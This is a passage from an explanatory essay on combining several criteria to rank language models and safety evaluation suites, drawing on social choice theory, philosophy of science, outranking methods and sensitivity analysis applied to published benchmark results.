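- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on how each criterion ranks those two, and not on how any other model did.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always decides the order, whatever the others say.

Pairwise majority violates social ordering because it can produce a cycle. Borda violates independence, as the example with suite Z showed. Kemeny also violates independence, though less obviously. Suppose two criteria rank three models A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by four to three, so A ranks first if they are the only models. When C is included, the Kemeny ranking is B, C, A, which has 8 pairwise disagreements with the criteria, while every other ranking has at least 10. Adding C has therefore moved B above A. Ranking the models by accuracy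 alone would meet the first four conditions, but it would make accuracy the dictator.

An average of scores on a fixed scale isn't on this list, because the theorem covers only rules that use rankings.

### Cycles and reversals on a real benchmark

*Beyond Arrow* looks for these problems in published results on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The results come from HELM, Stanford University's collection of evaluations, which records each model's accuracy, response time and output length. On formal logic, three models from 2023 and 2024 form a cycle.

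| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Time per question | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, each by two criteria to one. The other rules produce ties. Borda gives every model 3 points, and three rankings tie for best under Kemeny with 4 disagreements each.

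The search found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. However, a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle on any three of six metrics, which allows up to about 30,000 combinations per subject, so a particular comparison may well have no cycle. In a separate test with fixed sets of models and metrics, majority voting gave a coherent ranking in 98.3 per cent of comparisons with three models and three metrics, and in 80 per cent with nine models. Long leaderboards are more likely to contain a cycle than short ones because they have more sets of three models that could form one.

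Reversals are also common. For each subject, the researchers took the 15 most accurate models, ranked them by their average position on accuracy, time and length (Borda again), and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this changed the order of at least two of the original 15. On high school world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but its speed was between those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, so it lowered only Claude's rank on time. As with the cycles, the criterion is easy to meet, since 15 models make 105 pairs and one reversal is enough.

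### Rankings that cannot form a cycle

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible pattern of rankings. If some patterns never occur, majority voting can meet the other four conditions. *Beyond Arrow* tests for three kinds of structure that guarantee this, though the first two do so only when the number of criteria is odd.

Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that, by each criterion, one position is best and models get steadily worse as they move away from it on either side. The models could be lined up by size, for example, with the smallest being best on speed and a larger one best on accuracy. Single-peaked rankings prevent cycles because, of any three models on the line, the middle one is never the worst by any criterion, while in a cycle like the one on formal logic each model is worst once.

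On questions about human ageing, for example, accuracy favours a newer version of GPT-4, time favours GPT-3.5 and length favours an older GPT-4. If the models are placed in the order newer GPT-4, older GPT-4, GPT-3.5, each criterion ranks them lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction. The older GPT-4 is in the middle and beats each of the others on two of the three criteria.

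Rankings are group-separable if any set of models can be split into two groups so that every criterion ranks all of one group above all of the other. Suppose two large models are accurate and slow, and two small ones are fast and inaccurate. Accuracy ranks both large models above both small ones, and speed does the reverse. When rankings are group-separable, one of any three models is never ranked between the other two, whereas in a cycle each of the three is in the middle once.

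Rankings are near-identical if no two of them disagree about more than one pair of models. This mostly happens when the metrics measure the same thing.

The tests covered 83 sets of three to nine models. Each comparison used three metrics on one subject, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that had each property.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Coherent majority ranking |
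|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because its four accuracy metrics all check whether the answer matches, and differ only in how much extra text they allow. In the second row, two accuracy metrics that nearly always agree will outvote the efficiency metric, whatever its ranking. The ranking is coherent because accuracy is close to being a dictator. The repeated metrics give accuracy extra weight, just as testing toxicity three times gives toxicity extra weight in a suite.

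The bottom row is the relevant one for a real trade-off. Majority voting still works there about four times in five, but the structures explain only part of that. Random rankings of the same sets of models would be single-peaked 46 per cent of the time, more often than the real ones were. So benchmarks are naturally well behaved when the criteria agree, but it is doubtful that they are when the criteria conflict.

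A coherent ranking can also depend on which questions happened to be drawn. The researchers took the 3,825 comparisons on accuracy, time and length that had a coherent ranking and redrew the questions at random 10,000 times per subject (a bootstrap). On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1 per cent of the redraws, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6 per cent. Running times are also uncertain because they depend on the hardware and how busy it is. If each model's time could be off by up to 10 per cent in either direction, only 67 per cent of the rankings would be certain to hold.

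For criteria without a helpful structure, *Beyond Arrow* recommends a series of fallbacks.

1. Check the majority results directly. If they form a coherent ranking, report it.
2. If they don't, look for a model that beats every other one. A buyer who needs only one model can stop there.
3. If there is none, report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This is a shortlist, and the buyer's own priorities decide between its members.

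When seven conventional machine-learning methods were compared on accuracy, training time and prediction time across 80 OpenML datasets, only four datasets had one of the helpful structures. But 40 had a coherent ranking, another 21 had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist of fewer than seven methods. Although the first fallback is easy to carry out, the best reason to test for the structures is probably that one with a known cause, such as model size, gives some grounds to expect that the next model won't create a cycle.

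The shortlist can include a dominated suite, one that ranks below another on every criterion. Suppose three criteria rank four suites ABCD, DABC and CDAB, from best to worst. On most criteria, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so all four make the shortlist, even though A dominates B. Buyers can easily avoid this by removing dominated suites first.

### Published leaderboards under other rules

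Rofin and colleagues applied several voting rules to GLUE, a suite of language tasks with 30 systems on its leaderboard. Besides Borda, they used:

- plurality, which counts first places;
- Dowdall, which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on;
- Copeland, which subtracts a system's pairwise defeats from its pairwise victories;
- minimax, which ranks each system by its heaviest pairwise defeat.

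To measure reversals, they started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one by one, and counted how often an addition changed the order of the first two.

| Rule | Tied systems | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 | 0 |
| Copeland | 6 | 2.8 |
| Minimax | 21 | 2.9 |
| Plurality | 25 | 5.3 |
| Borda | 0 | 8.0 |
| Dowdall | 0 | 9.1 |

Copeland looks like the best compromise among the voting rules. Minimax and plurality are designed to find a winner, and they leave most of the other systems tied.

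The choice of rule also affected the claim, made at the time, that AI systems had overtaken humans on GLUE. The human baseline ranked 15th by mean score but second under plurality and Dowdall, because humans were the best at several tasks and those two rules reward first places heavily. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor, humans came first under three of the rules. No single ranking is the true one, and the best rule depends on what the ranking is for. Plurality is a poor fit for a company that wants a system with no weak spots. For such cases, Rofin and colleagues suggest a "threshold" rule, which favours the system that is worst on the fewest tasks. In the example with five criteria, it would choose Y.

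Rules based on pairwise majority also work when scores are missing, because they can skip any comparison with a missing score, whereas an average would need a made-up value. Skipping would help with agent benchmarks that some models can't complete, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick on AgentHarm.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, argue for the Kemeny ranking, partly because it is the only rule that satisfies three conditions they consider natural. One is that a system that wins all its pairwise comparisons comes first. Another is that a system ranked above another on both halves of a benchmark is also ranked above it on the whole. But finding the Kemeny ranking can take a lot of computing. Three systems have 6 possible rankings, ten have 3.6 million, and no known method is fast in every case. In practice, Colombo and colleagues therefore approximate it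 with Borda, which never has more than five times the smallest possible number of disagreements. This guarantee is loose, and in the example with X, Y and Z, Borda picks a different winner from Kemeny.

Colombo and colleagues compared Borda rankings with rankings by mean score using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 on XTREME, a suite covering many languages. On each suite, the same system came first under both rules, but the system ranked third on XTREME by mean score was sixth by Borda.

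Rofin and colleagues report much lower correlations between the mean and Borda rankings than Colombo and colleagues do, 0.41 on GLUE and 0.24 on SuperGLUE. The SuperGLUE figure can't be right, because they also report that the two rules agreed on which five of the 22 systems were best and which seven were worst. Even if the rules disagreed about every pair within the top, middle and bottom groups, the correlation would be 0.34. The higher figures from Colombo and colleagues are more believable, so switching from the mean to Borda usually reorders neighbouring systems without changing the broad order.

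Colombo and colleagues also tested robustness by simulating 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversing the true order on some of the tasks. In three settings, the mean ranked more than three quarters of the pairs of systems wrongly after 2, 3 and 5 tasks were corrupted, respectively. The most robust version of Borda reached that error rate only after 10 or 11 were corrupted. The simulation favours Borda somewhat, because in most settings the corrupted tasks had larger gaps between systems than the uncorrupted ones, and Borda ignores the size of gaps. Still, a faulty task with extreme scores is a realistic problem, and using rankings limits its effect.

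Voting rules ignore the size of the gaps between scores, which is less helpful when the gaps are tiny. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on extracting facts from medical reports. The Kemeny ranking put Mistral Small first, while Llama-4 Maverick had the highest average, 0.81 to 0.80. The margins of error overlapped so much that neither lead was meaningful, which a ranking alone would not have shown. Spaanderman and colleagues say that no model had a significant advantage.

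### Diverse suites have less stable rankings

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) argues that designing a suite to avoid reversals means giving up some diversity. Zhang and Hardt measure a suite's diversity as 1 − W, where W is Kendall's measure of agreement between rankings. A suite that repeats a single task has a diversity of 0, and one whose tasks rank the models at random has a diversity close to 1.

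Zhang and Hardt measured stability on eleven leaderboards that use win rates. For each, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the selection of weaker models that would most disturb the order of those top models. On more than half of the leaderboards, some model could move at least half the length of the top list. Most of these lists had only about five models, so that can mean moving two places. The more diverse suites tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.50 or 0.61 depending on how the disturbance was measured.

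For seven suites that average scores, one study replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their expected order, which is equivalent to reducing the task's weight. The correlations between a suite's diversity and how much its ranking could change were higher for these suites, at 0.77 and 0.96. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and a model could move by 86 per cent of the length of the ranking. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and a model could move by 33 per cent. GLUE was an exception, because a model could move by 72 per cent even though the suite's diversity was only 0.16.

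Both tests measure how far a ranking could move in the worst case, not how far it usually moves. Part of the trade-off is logically unavoidable, because no change of weights or rivals can alter a ranking on which all the tasks agree. Stability is therefore a poor goal in itself. For example, dropping the over-refusal tests from a safety suite would make its ranking more stable but give users less information.

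A developer could deliberately manipulate a ranking by training a model on some of the benchmark's tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks this would take to reach first place, assuming the model gets a perfect score on each of those tasks and its scores on the rest stay the same. The table gives the median across models for MMLU and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

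| Rule | MMLU, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean score is easy to rig because large gains on a few tasks make up for small deficits on many others. Raising one score from 30 to 100 per cent cancels a two-point deficit on each of 35 other tasks. Under the mean win rate, the same improvement earns first place on only one task, however large the margin.

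The main worry is models already near the top, since their developers have the most to gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49 per cent of the models could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under the mean win rate, and 0.33 per cent under pairwise majority, a difference well within the margin of error. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of rivals. A developer could instead enter extra models, as the seller of suite Y would gain from entering Z. This tactic works against win rates but not against a plain mean. HELM's designers switched one of their leaderboards from mean win rate to mean score in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared.

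### The same problem in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have argued about a very similar problem, how scientists should choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn proposed in 1977 that they rely on accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Boyer-Kassem (2026) explains in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* that these criteria are imprecise and can conflict, and that scientists may weight them differently. Kuhn concluded that there is "no unique algorithm" for choosing a theory, so two scientists can disagree and both be rational.

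Okasha (2011), in *Theory choice and social choice*, argued that Arrow's theorem may apply to theory choice if the criteria are treated as voters and the theories as candidates. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to combine the criteria, but if Arrow's conditions are all reasonable requirements, there is no acceptable way. That would threaten the rationality of science more than Kuhn's view did.

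Okasha explores a way out that comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's theorem assumes that each voter supplies only an ordering. If voters also supply the sizes of the gaps between options, on scales that can be compared across voters, some rules meet the other conditions. *Theory choice and social choice* applies this to two established methods of inference. Bayesian reasoning expresses a theory's prior plausibility and its fit with the data as probabilities and multiplies them. Statistical model selection often uses an explicit trade-off rate between fit and simplicity. Under Akaike's criterion, an extra adjustable parameter is worth adding only if it raises the logarithm of the likelihood by more than one.

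Few scientific criteria come with such a scale, however. Counting parameters can measure the simplicity of two curves through the same data, but it is hard to see what one would count for a theory of evolution. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes using the same set of grades for every criterion. This requires less than a numerical scale does, but "good" for simplicity still has to mean as much as "good" for accuracy, which implies a trade-off between the two.

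The other way out is to question universal domain, the assumption that every pattern of rankings can occur. In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, Morreau (2013) uses a toy model of science to argue that this assumption is wrong for choosing theories. A voter can come to prefer any candidate, but a straight line is simpler than a parabola whatever the data, so a rule for combining the criteria never has to handle a ranking in which the parabola is simpler. This is only a partial escape, because other versions of Arrow's theorem require only a domain that is "rich" in a technical sense, and Morreau finds that his toy science contains such domains.

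*Beyond Arrow* takes the same route for benchmarks but concedes that Arrow's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a suite that never produces some of the patterns. Its results support Morreau's point for metrics that mostly agree. Where accuracy competes with speed and length, enough patterns occur to produce a cycle or some other incoherence about one time in five. *Scientific rationality by degrees* responds that rationality comes in degrees and a choice can be rational enough. A buyer could reasonably take that view of a rule that avoids these problems about four times in five, as long as somebody checks for the cases where it fails.

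Sen's approach is more promising for benchmarks than for scientific theories, because most benchmark results are already numbers. In the formal logic cycle, for example, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by two votes to one. It won on speed by 0.08 seconds per answer and on length by about a sixth of a character per answer, while GPT-4 was 25 percentage points more accurate. A buyer who thinks the extra accuracy outweighs those two differences can rank GPT-4 above GPT-3.5, which removes the cycle.

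## Comparisons without an agreed trade-off rate

The buyer who ranked GPT-4 above GPT-3.5 needed only a rough idea of what accuracy is worth, because the gap in accuracy was so large. Other choices are closer. Suppose an evaluator needs a safety suite to help decide whether to release a model. The Broad suite tests 18 of 20 risks with short questions and costs £4,000. The Narrow suite tests 6 of those risks with realistic tasks and expert judges, and costs £12,000. The evaluator has studied both and can't say that either is better.

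### No common unit, or no comparison at all

Two things can lack a common unit and still be easy to compare. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) defines incommensurable items as ones that "lack a common measure", though it notes that philosophers have used the word for many loosely related ideas. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), gives the example of someone who clearly prefers oatmeal to cereal for breakfast but can't say by how much. Similarly, if Broad's questions were so poor that its scores meant almost nothing, the evaluator would choose Narrow without needing a trade-off rate for validity. Two options are strictly incomparable only if neither is better than the other, they aren't equal, and no other positive comparison holds between them.

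Broad and Narrow are also easy to compare on coverage alone, but it is hard to say which is better overall for this release decision. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two options can be unequal without either being better.

1. Neither Broad nor Narrow is better than the other.
2. Broad+, the same suite at £50 less, is better than Broad.
3. Broad+ is not better than Narrow.
4. If Broad and Narrow were equally good, anything better than Broad would also be better than Narrow.
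5. So Broad and Narrow are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better.

The philosopher Joseph Raz made the same argument about a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. The second premise is safe because Broad+ dominates Broad, and the fourth follows from what "equally good" means. The first and third are more doubtful because they require it to be false that one suite is better, which is a stronger claim than saying the evaluator can't tell which is better.

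The small-improvement argument is a useful way to test whether two options are tied, even for readers who doubt its conclusion. Chia and colleagues called models equally good when neither dominated the other. If two such models were equally good, raising one's accuracy by a hundredth of a point would make it better than the other, which few buyers would accept.

### Why neither suite seems better

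Perhaps one suite is better and the evaluator doesn't know which. Suppose that, net of cost, Narrow could be worth anything from £10,000 less than Broad to £10,000 more, with every value equally likely. Cutting Broad's price by £50 raises the chance that it is the better buy from 50 to only 50.25 per cent, so the evaluator would naturally hesitate to call Broad+ better than Narrow, even though the two are fully comparable. The evaluator needs more information, which could come from running both suites on older models whose behaviour in real use is known. If no more information is available, the evaluator can choose the suite with the higher expected value, which in this example is Broad+, by £50.

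John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. The word "bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs can't settle, and "better suite" may have them too. It would then be neither true nor false that Narrow is better, and it might also be indeterminate which suite the evaluator is justified in choosing. More test runs wouldn't settle the comparison, but a regulator could make the standard more precise, for example by specifying that the better suite is the one more likely to catch a failure serious enough to stop a release. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out true incommensurability, but Andersson and Hsieh report many counterexamples to the principle behind this argument. The simpler claim that "better" is sometimes vague doesn't depend on that principle.

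Raz holds that such options are incomparable, and that a chooser with good reasons for each may take either. Whether this is acceptable depends on what a justified choice requires. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, or choosing something at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, or choosing something that isn't worse than any alternative. If Broad and Narrow are incomparable, neither is optimal but both are maximal, so an evaluator can justify choosing either one only if a justified choice doesn't have to be optimal.

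Ruth Chang thinks the options are comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Applied to the suites, her argument starts with Broad and removes one tested risk at a time. The last version tests a single risk, badly, so it is clearly worse than Narrow and therefore comparable with it. Chang argues that one small change can't make comparable things incomparable, so Broad must also be comparable with Narrow. This looks like the argument that losing one hair never makes anyone bald, which leads to a false conclusion if repeated often enough. If Chang is right, the evaluator may choose either suite, and committing to it creates a new reason to keep it.

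Investigating first usually makes sense, because more evidence can show whether the evaluator was undecided for lack of information. If the evaluator learns everything relevant about both suites and a £50 discount on one of them still doesn't settle the choice, missing facts are probably not the explanation.

### Floors and priority orders

An evaluator can rule out some options without settling the philosophical questions. The table adds three hypothetical suites to Broad and Narrow. Experts have rated each suite's validity and resistance to gaming from 0 to 10.

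| Suite | Risks tested, out of 20 | Validity | Resistance to gaming | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 18 | 4 | 3 | £4,000 |
| Narrow | 6 | 9 | 7 | £12,000 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 6 | £9,000 |
| Private | 10 | 6 | 9 | £20,000 |
| Old | 10 | 5 | 2 | £9,500 |

The most cautious method is to remove dominated options and report the rest. Mixed dominates Old, so Old is removed and the other four suites remain. This method is hard to dispute but doesn't narrow the choice much, especially when there are many criteria. It also gives tiny differences too much weight. If Old's price fell to £8,999, it would return to the list for being £1 cheaper than Mixed, despite being worse on everything else.

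The evaluator can shorten the list by setting a minimum requirement for each important criterion and rejecting any suite that misses one. Suppose a suite must test at least 10 risks, score at least 5 for validity and cost no more than £15,000. Broad fails on validity, Narrow on coverage and Private on cost, which leaves Mixed and Old. Old passes even though Mixed dominates it, so the evaluator should still remove dominated suites. Minimum requirements can also rule out every suite, as they would here if the required validity score were 8. They also reject near misses, so a suite that tested 9 risks superbly would fail while Old passed.

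Floors suit people who want something good enough, whom philosophers call satisficers. They also suit cases where a criterion matters a great deal up to a point and much less beyond it. A hospital might need a suite to test for dangerous medical advice but care little whether it uses 500 prompts or 600.

A strict priority order ranks the criteria and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. It produces a complete ranking and never puts a dominated suite first. With validity first, the ranking is Narrow, Mixed, Private, Old, Broad. With coverage first and validity second, it is Broad, Mixed, Private, Old, Narrow. Broad and Narrow swap first and last place, so the ranking depends heavily on which criterion comes first.

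Strict priority is still a trade-off, and the most extreme one possible. If validity comes first, a suite rated 9.0 for validity beats one rated 8.9, even if the second tests three times as many risks. James Griffin calls this "trumping", where any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. Trumping may be right for consent or legality, but it is hard to believe that a tenth of a point on an expert's rating should have the same force.

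Treating small differences as ties can create a cycle. Suppose suites A, B and C have validity ratings of 9, 8 and 7 and test 6, 10 and 14 risks, and the evaluator ignores validity differences of one point. B then beats A on coverage and C beats B on coverage, but A beats C on validity. Fixed bands, such as "good" for 8 and above, prevent the cycle but bring back the problem of near misses.

### Outranking with a veto

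Bernard Roy and others in France developed outranking methods in the late 1960s, after they ran into practical difficulties with adding up scores. One option outranks another if there are enough reasons to consider it at least as good and no strong reason to think otherwise. The best-known family of these methods is ELECTRE. Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* describes its oldest and simplest member, ELECTRE I.

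1. Give each criterion a number of votes.
2. For each pair of options x and y, calculate the concordance index, c(x, y) = (votes of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y) / (all votes).
3. Check that the index reaches a chosen majority.
4. Check for vetoes. If y leads x by more than a set amount on any criterion, x doesn't outrank y, however many votes it has.
5. Shortlist a group of options that don't outrank one another, such that some member of the group outranks every option outside it.

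Suppose validity gets two votes and the other three criteria get one each, and the required majority is 55 per cent. A lead of more than 8 risks, 4 rating points or £10,000 triggers a veto. Narrow then outranks Mixed because it is better on validity and resistance to gaming, which have three of the five votes. Mixed outranks Broad for the same reason. Narrow would also outrank Broad, but Broad tests 12 more risks, which triggers the veto. Narrow outranks Private and Old, so the shortlist is Narrow and Broad, the two suites the evaluator originally couldn't compare.

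The votes are not trade-off rates, because they don't set how much cost is worth a point of validity. They also don't need to be precise. If the other criteria split the remaining votes equally, any share for validity from 33 to 45 per cent gives the same result here, because the same groups of criteria still have a majority.

The vetoes matter more. If the coverage veto required a lead of more than 15 risks instead of 8, Narrow would outrank Broad and be the only suite left. Bouyssou suggests setting a veto by imagining two options, one of which is far worse on a single criterion and better on all the others. If the evaluator would still call that option at least as good, the criterion needs no veto. Otherwise, the evaluator narrows the gap on that criterion until the option seems at least as good, and sets the veto just above that gap.

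*Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) describes later versions that handle imprecise scores. A difference below one threshold counts as indifference, one above a higher threshold as a clear preference, and anything in between as hesitation. These versions also allow "incomparable" as a separate result for pairs with no clear reasons for preference or indifference.

The example also shows the main weaknesses of ELECTRE I. Narrow outranks Mixed and Mixed outranks Broad, yet Narrow doesn't outrank Broad. Broad makes the shortlist although Mixed, which outranks it, does not. If Narrow's owners withdrew it, Mixed would join the shortlist and Broad would drop out. Figueira and colleagues consider ELECTRE methods better suited to problems with more than five criteria, up to about a dozen, so a real comparison should probably use more than the four here.

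### Testing whether a system belongs on the list

A list of non-dominated systems can change if someone tests them on different data. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. It notes that the order of two classifiers can reverse from one dataset to the next, and that any set of datasets is only a sample. It recommends avoiding a combined score unless the problem supplies one.

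Their alternative considers every reasonable way of combining the criteria at once. A utility function turns a set of results, such as 90 per cent accuracy and a fast running time, into one number. A function is allowed if it never penalises an improvement and if it respects the size of gaps on criteria where the size means something. Accuracy is such a criterion, while "fast, medium, slow" has only an order. Classifier C dominates C′ in this generalised sense if

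average of u(C) ≥ average of u(C′) for every allowed utility function u,

where the averages are over datasets. The classifiers that no other strictly dominates form what Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, call the GSD-front.

A small example has three classifiers, C1, C2 and C3, and four datasets. C2 dominates C1 on every dataset, so only C2 and C3 need to be compared on accuracy and training time.

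| Dataset | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| Dataset 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| Dataset 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| Dataset 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C3 is better on the first two datasets and C2 on the last two, so neither dominates the other dataset by dataset. But if all four datasets are equally likely, it doesn't matter which dataset each result came from. Both classifiers have results of 0.75 slow, 0.85 fast and 0.91 fast. The remaining result is 0.99 slow for C3 and 0.96 slow for C2, so C3 has the higher average under every allowed utility function.

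This reasoning treats datasets as interchangeable, which could be a serious mistake in safety testing. If the first dataset covered insults and the fourth covered nerve agents, C3's better result on insults shouldn't cancel its worse result on nerve agents. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores differences between kinds of dataset, and suggest grouping the datasets and comparing the classifiers within each group.

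In their main experiment, they compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets from the OpenML platform, using accuracy, training time and prediction time. The ordinary Pareto set contained all seven, while the GSD-front contained only random forest, a single decision tree and k-nearest neighbours. The decision tree dominated the other four, including XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. Dominance has to hold even for a utility function that puts almost all its weight on accuracy, so the single tree must have been at least as accurate on average as XGBoost. This is surprising, and may be partly due to the data, since OpenML's users can upload results with different settings.

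Those three classifiers are the front for these datasets. To draw a conclusion about datasets in general, Jansen and colleagues test whether a chosen classifier belongs on the front. For each rival, they assume that the rival dominates the classifier, then test this assumption by comparing the actual results with many random reshufflings of those results. The classifier passes if they reject the assumption for every rival.

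They also tested whether any of six rivals dominated a support vector machine, another standard classifier. With an overall error rate of 5 per cent across the tests, they could rule out domination by four of the rivals, but not by the decision tree or logistic regression. The result for those four would hold even if about 7 of the 80 datasets came from an unrelated source. When they ignored the size of the gaps in accuracy, no comparison was significant, so using that information helps the method a lot.

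*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to human writing and five methods of generating text from a language model. It used 50 prompts, an automatic quality score and ratings from two of the authors, who didn't know which texts were human. Human writing passed against all five methods. It also had the highest average on every criterion, but passing the test shows only that no other method dominates it. The result would hold if one of the 50 prompts were unrepresentative, but not if more were. The automatic score is a weighted mean of three other measures, so the comparison still depends on a choice of weights.

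### Keeping two outcomes separate

Evaluators can also calculate a total but limit what they conclude from it. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI research assistants on 20 scientific tasks. Its rubric gives up to 75 points for scientific quality and up to 25 for research execution, which covers whether someone else could trace and repeat the work. Both scores are primary outcomes, and the total out of 100 is secondary. If the two primary outcomes "materially disagree", the rubric forbids calling an assistant generally superior based on the total alone.

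Suppose one assistant scores 60 for quality and 5 for execution, and another scores 42 and 22. The first has the higher total, 65 to 64, but a scientist who has to defend the analysis in court might well prefer the second. Under the rule, the evaluator would report both results and claim no overall winner.

The published rubric doesn't specify how large a disagreement must be to count as material, which leaves room to apply the rule selectively. It also avoids a fixed trade-off only between the two outcomes. Within scientific quality, it still sets one, with the methods worth 13 points and the precision of the claims worth 5. Brueckner and colleagues call these weights "normative priorities" and report the separate criteria so that readers can apply their own.

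The rule didn't restrict their own conclusion, because one assistant, K-Dense BYOK, led on both outcomes. Their company makes K-Dense BYOK. They disclose this conflict of interest, and also that they used a single AI judge that could tell which assistant had produced each answer. A comparison in which their product won on the total but lost on one outcome would test the rule better.

### Whether refusing weights only hides them

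Chia and colleagues argue that practitioners must decide how important each metric is. On this view, an evaluator who publishes a list without weights leaves the weighting to the buyer, who will do it privately and perhaps carelessly. The methods above also contain value judgments. Somebody chose the floor of 10 risks, put validity first or set the veto at 8 risks, and each choice could determine the winner.

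The objection is right that these judgments should be public. But we can infer much less from a choice than a full set of weights. For example, the buyer who chose suite B over A at £1,500 per extra risk showed that covering another risk was worth at least that much, but not whether it was worth £1,600 or £5,000. Suppose a new suite covers four more risks than B for another £7,200, or £1,800 each. An analyst who had recorded the buyer's price as £2,000 would recommend it, but the buyer never stated that price. It would be more accurate to record a range of prices and ask the buyer again about the new suite.

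A partial ranking can still guide the choice. Nobody who accepts the scores in the table should buy Old while Mixed is available, whatever they think validity is worth. The evaluator can publish that conclusion for all buyers and let each choose among the other four suites. A buyer who can't rank those four can still pick one that isn't worse than any other.

A series of choices that each seem permissible can leave an agency worse off. Suppose an agency pays £4,000 a year for Broad, then switches to Narrow at £12,050, which it considers neither better nor worse than Broad at £4,000. A year later it switches back to Broad, which now costs £4,050. The agency is now paying £50 more for the suite it started with. Broome answers that an agency that chose Narrow over Broad at £4,000 has also rejected Broad at any higher price, and should switch back only if it now thinks its earlier choice was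 wrong. To apply this rule, the agency needs a record of the suites it turned down and their prices.

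## Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

A buyer who settles on weights is rarely sure of them. Someone who gives coverage 40 per cent of the weight might accept 30 or 50, so a ranking that holds only at 40 isn't much use. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs of a comparison to see whether the result changes.

BenchRisk, the expert scoring of 26 benchmarks, is a good example to test because McGregor and colleagues published every score. They rank the benchmarks by a plain average of the scores on five dimensions, so each dimension has 20 per cent of the weight. These are five of the 26 benchmarks.

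| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74.0 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 60.6 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51.2 |
| HellaSwag | 5 | 43 | 59 | 68 | 34 | 41.8 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0 | 12 | 59 | 20 | 35 | 25.2 |

Checking for dominance requires no weights, but it is little help in choosing among these 26 benchmarks. Eight are non-dominated, including RealToxicityPrompts, which has the second-lowest mean. It is non-dominated only because it scores one point higher than HellaSwag on intelligibility and ties with it on comprehensiveness. ARC-AGI-Private has the second-highest mean but is dominated, because AILuminate scores higher on all five dimensions. Someone who couldn't use AILuminate would still want to consider ARC-AGI-Private.

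### Dropping a criterion

The simplest test is to remove one criterion at a time and rank the options again. AILuminate stays more than ten points ahead whichever criterion is removed. ARC-AGI-Private keeps second place in four of the five cases, but WinoGrande overtakes it when longevity is removed, averaging 63 to its 62.75.

The published scores are whole numbers, so rounding alone could explain that quarter of a point, and the two are effectively tied. ARC-AGI-Private's 9.4-point lead therefore comes entirely from longevity.

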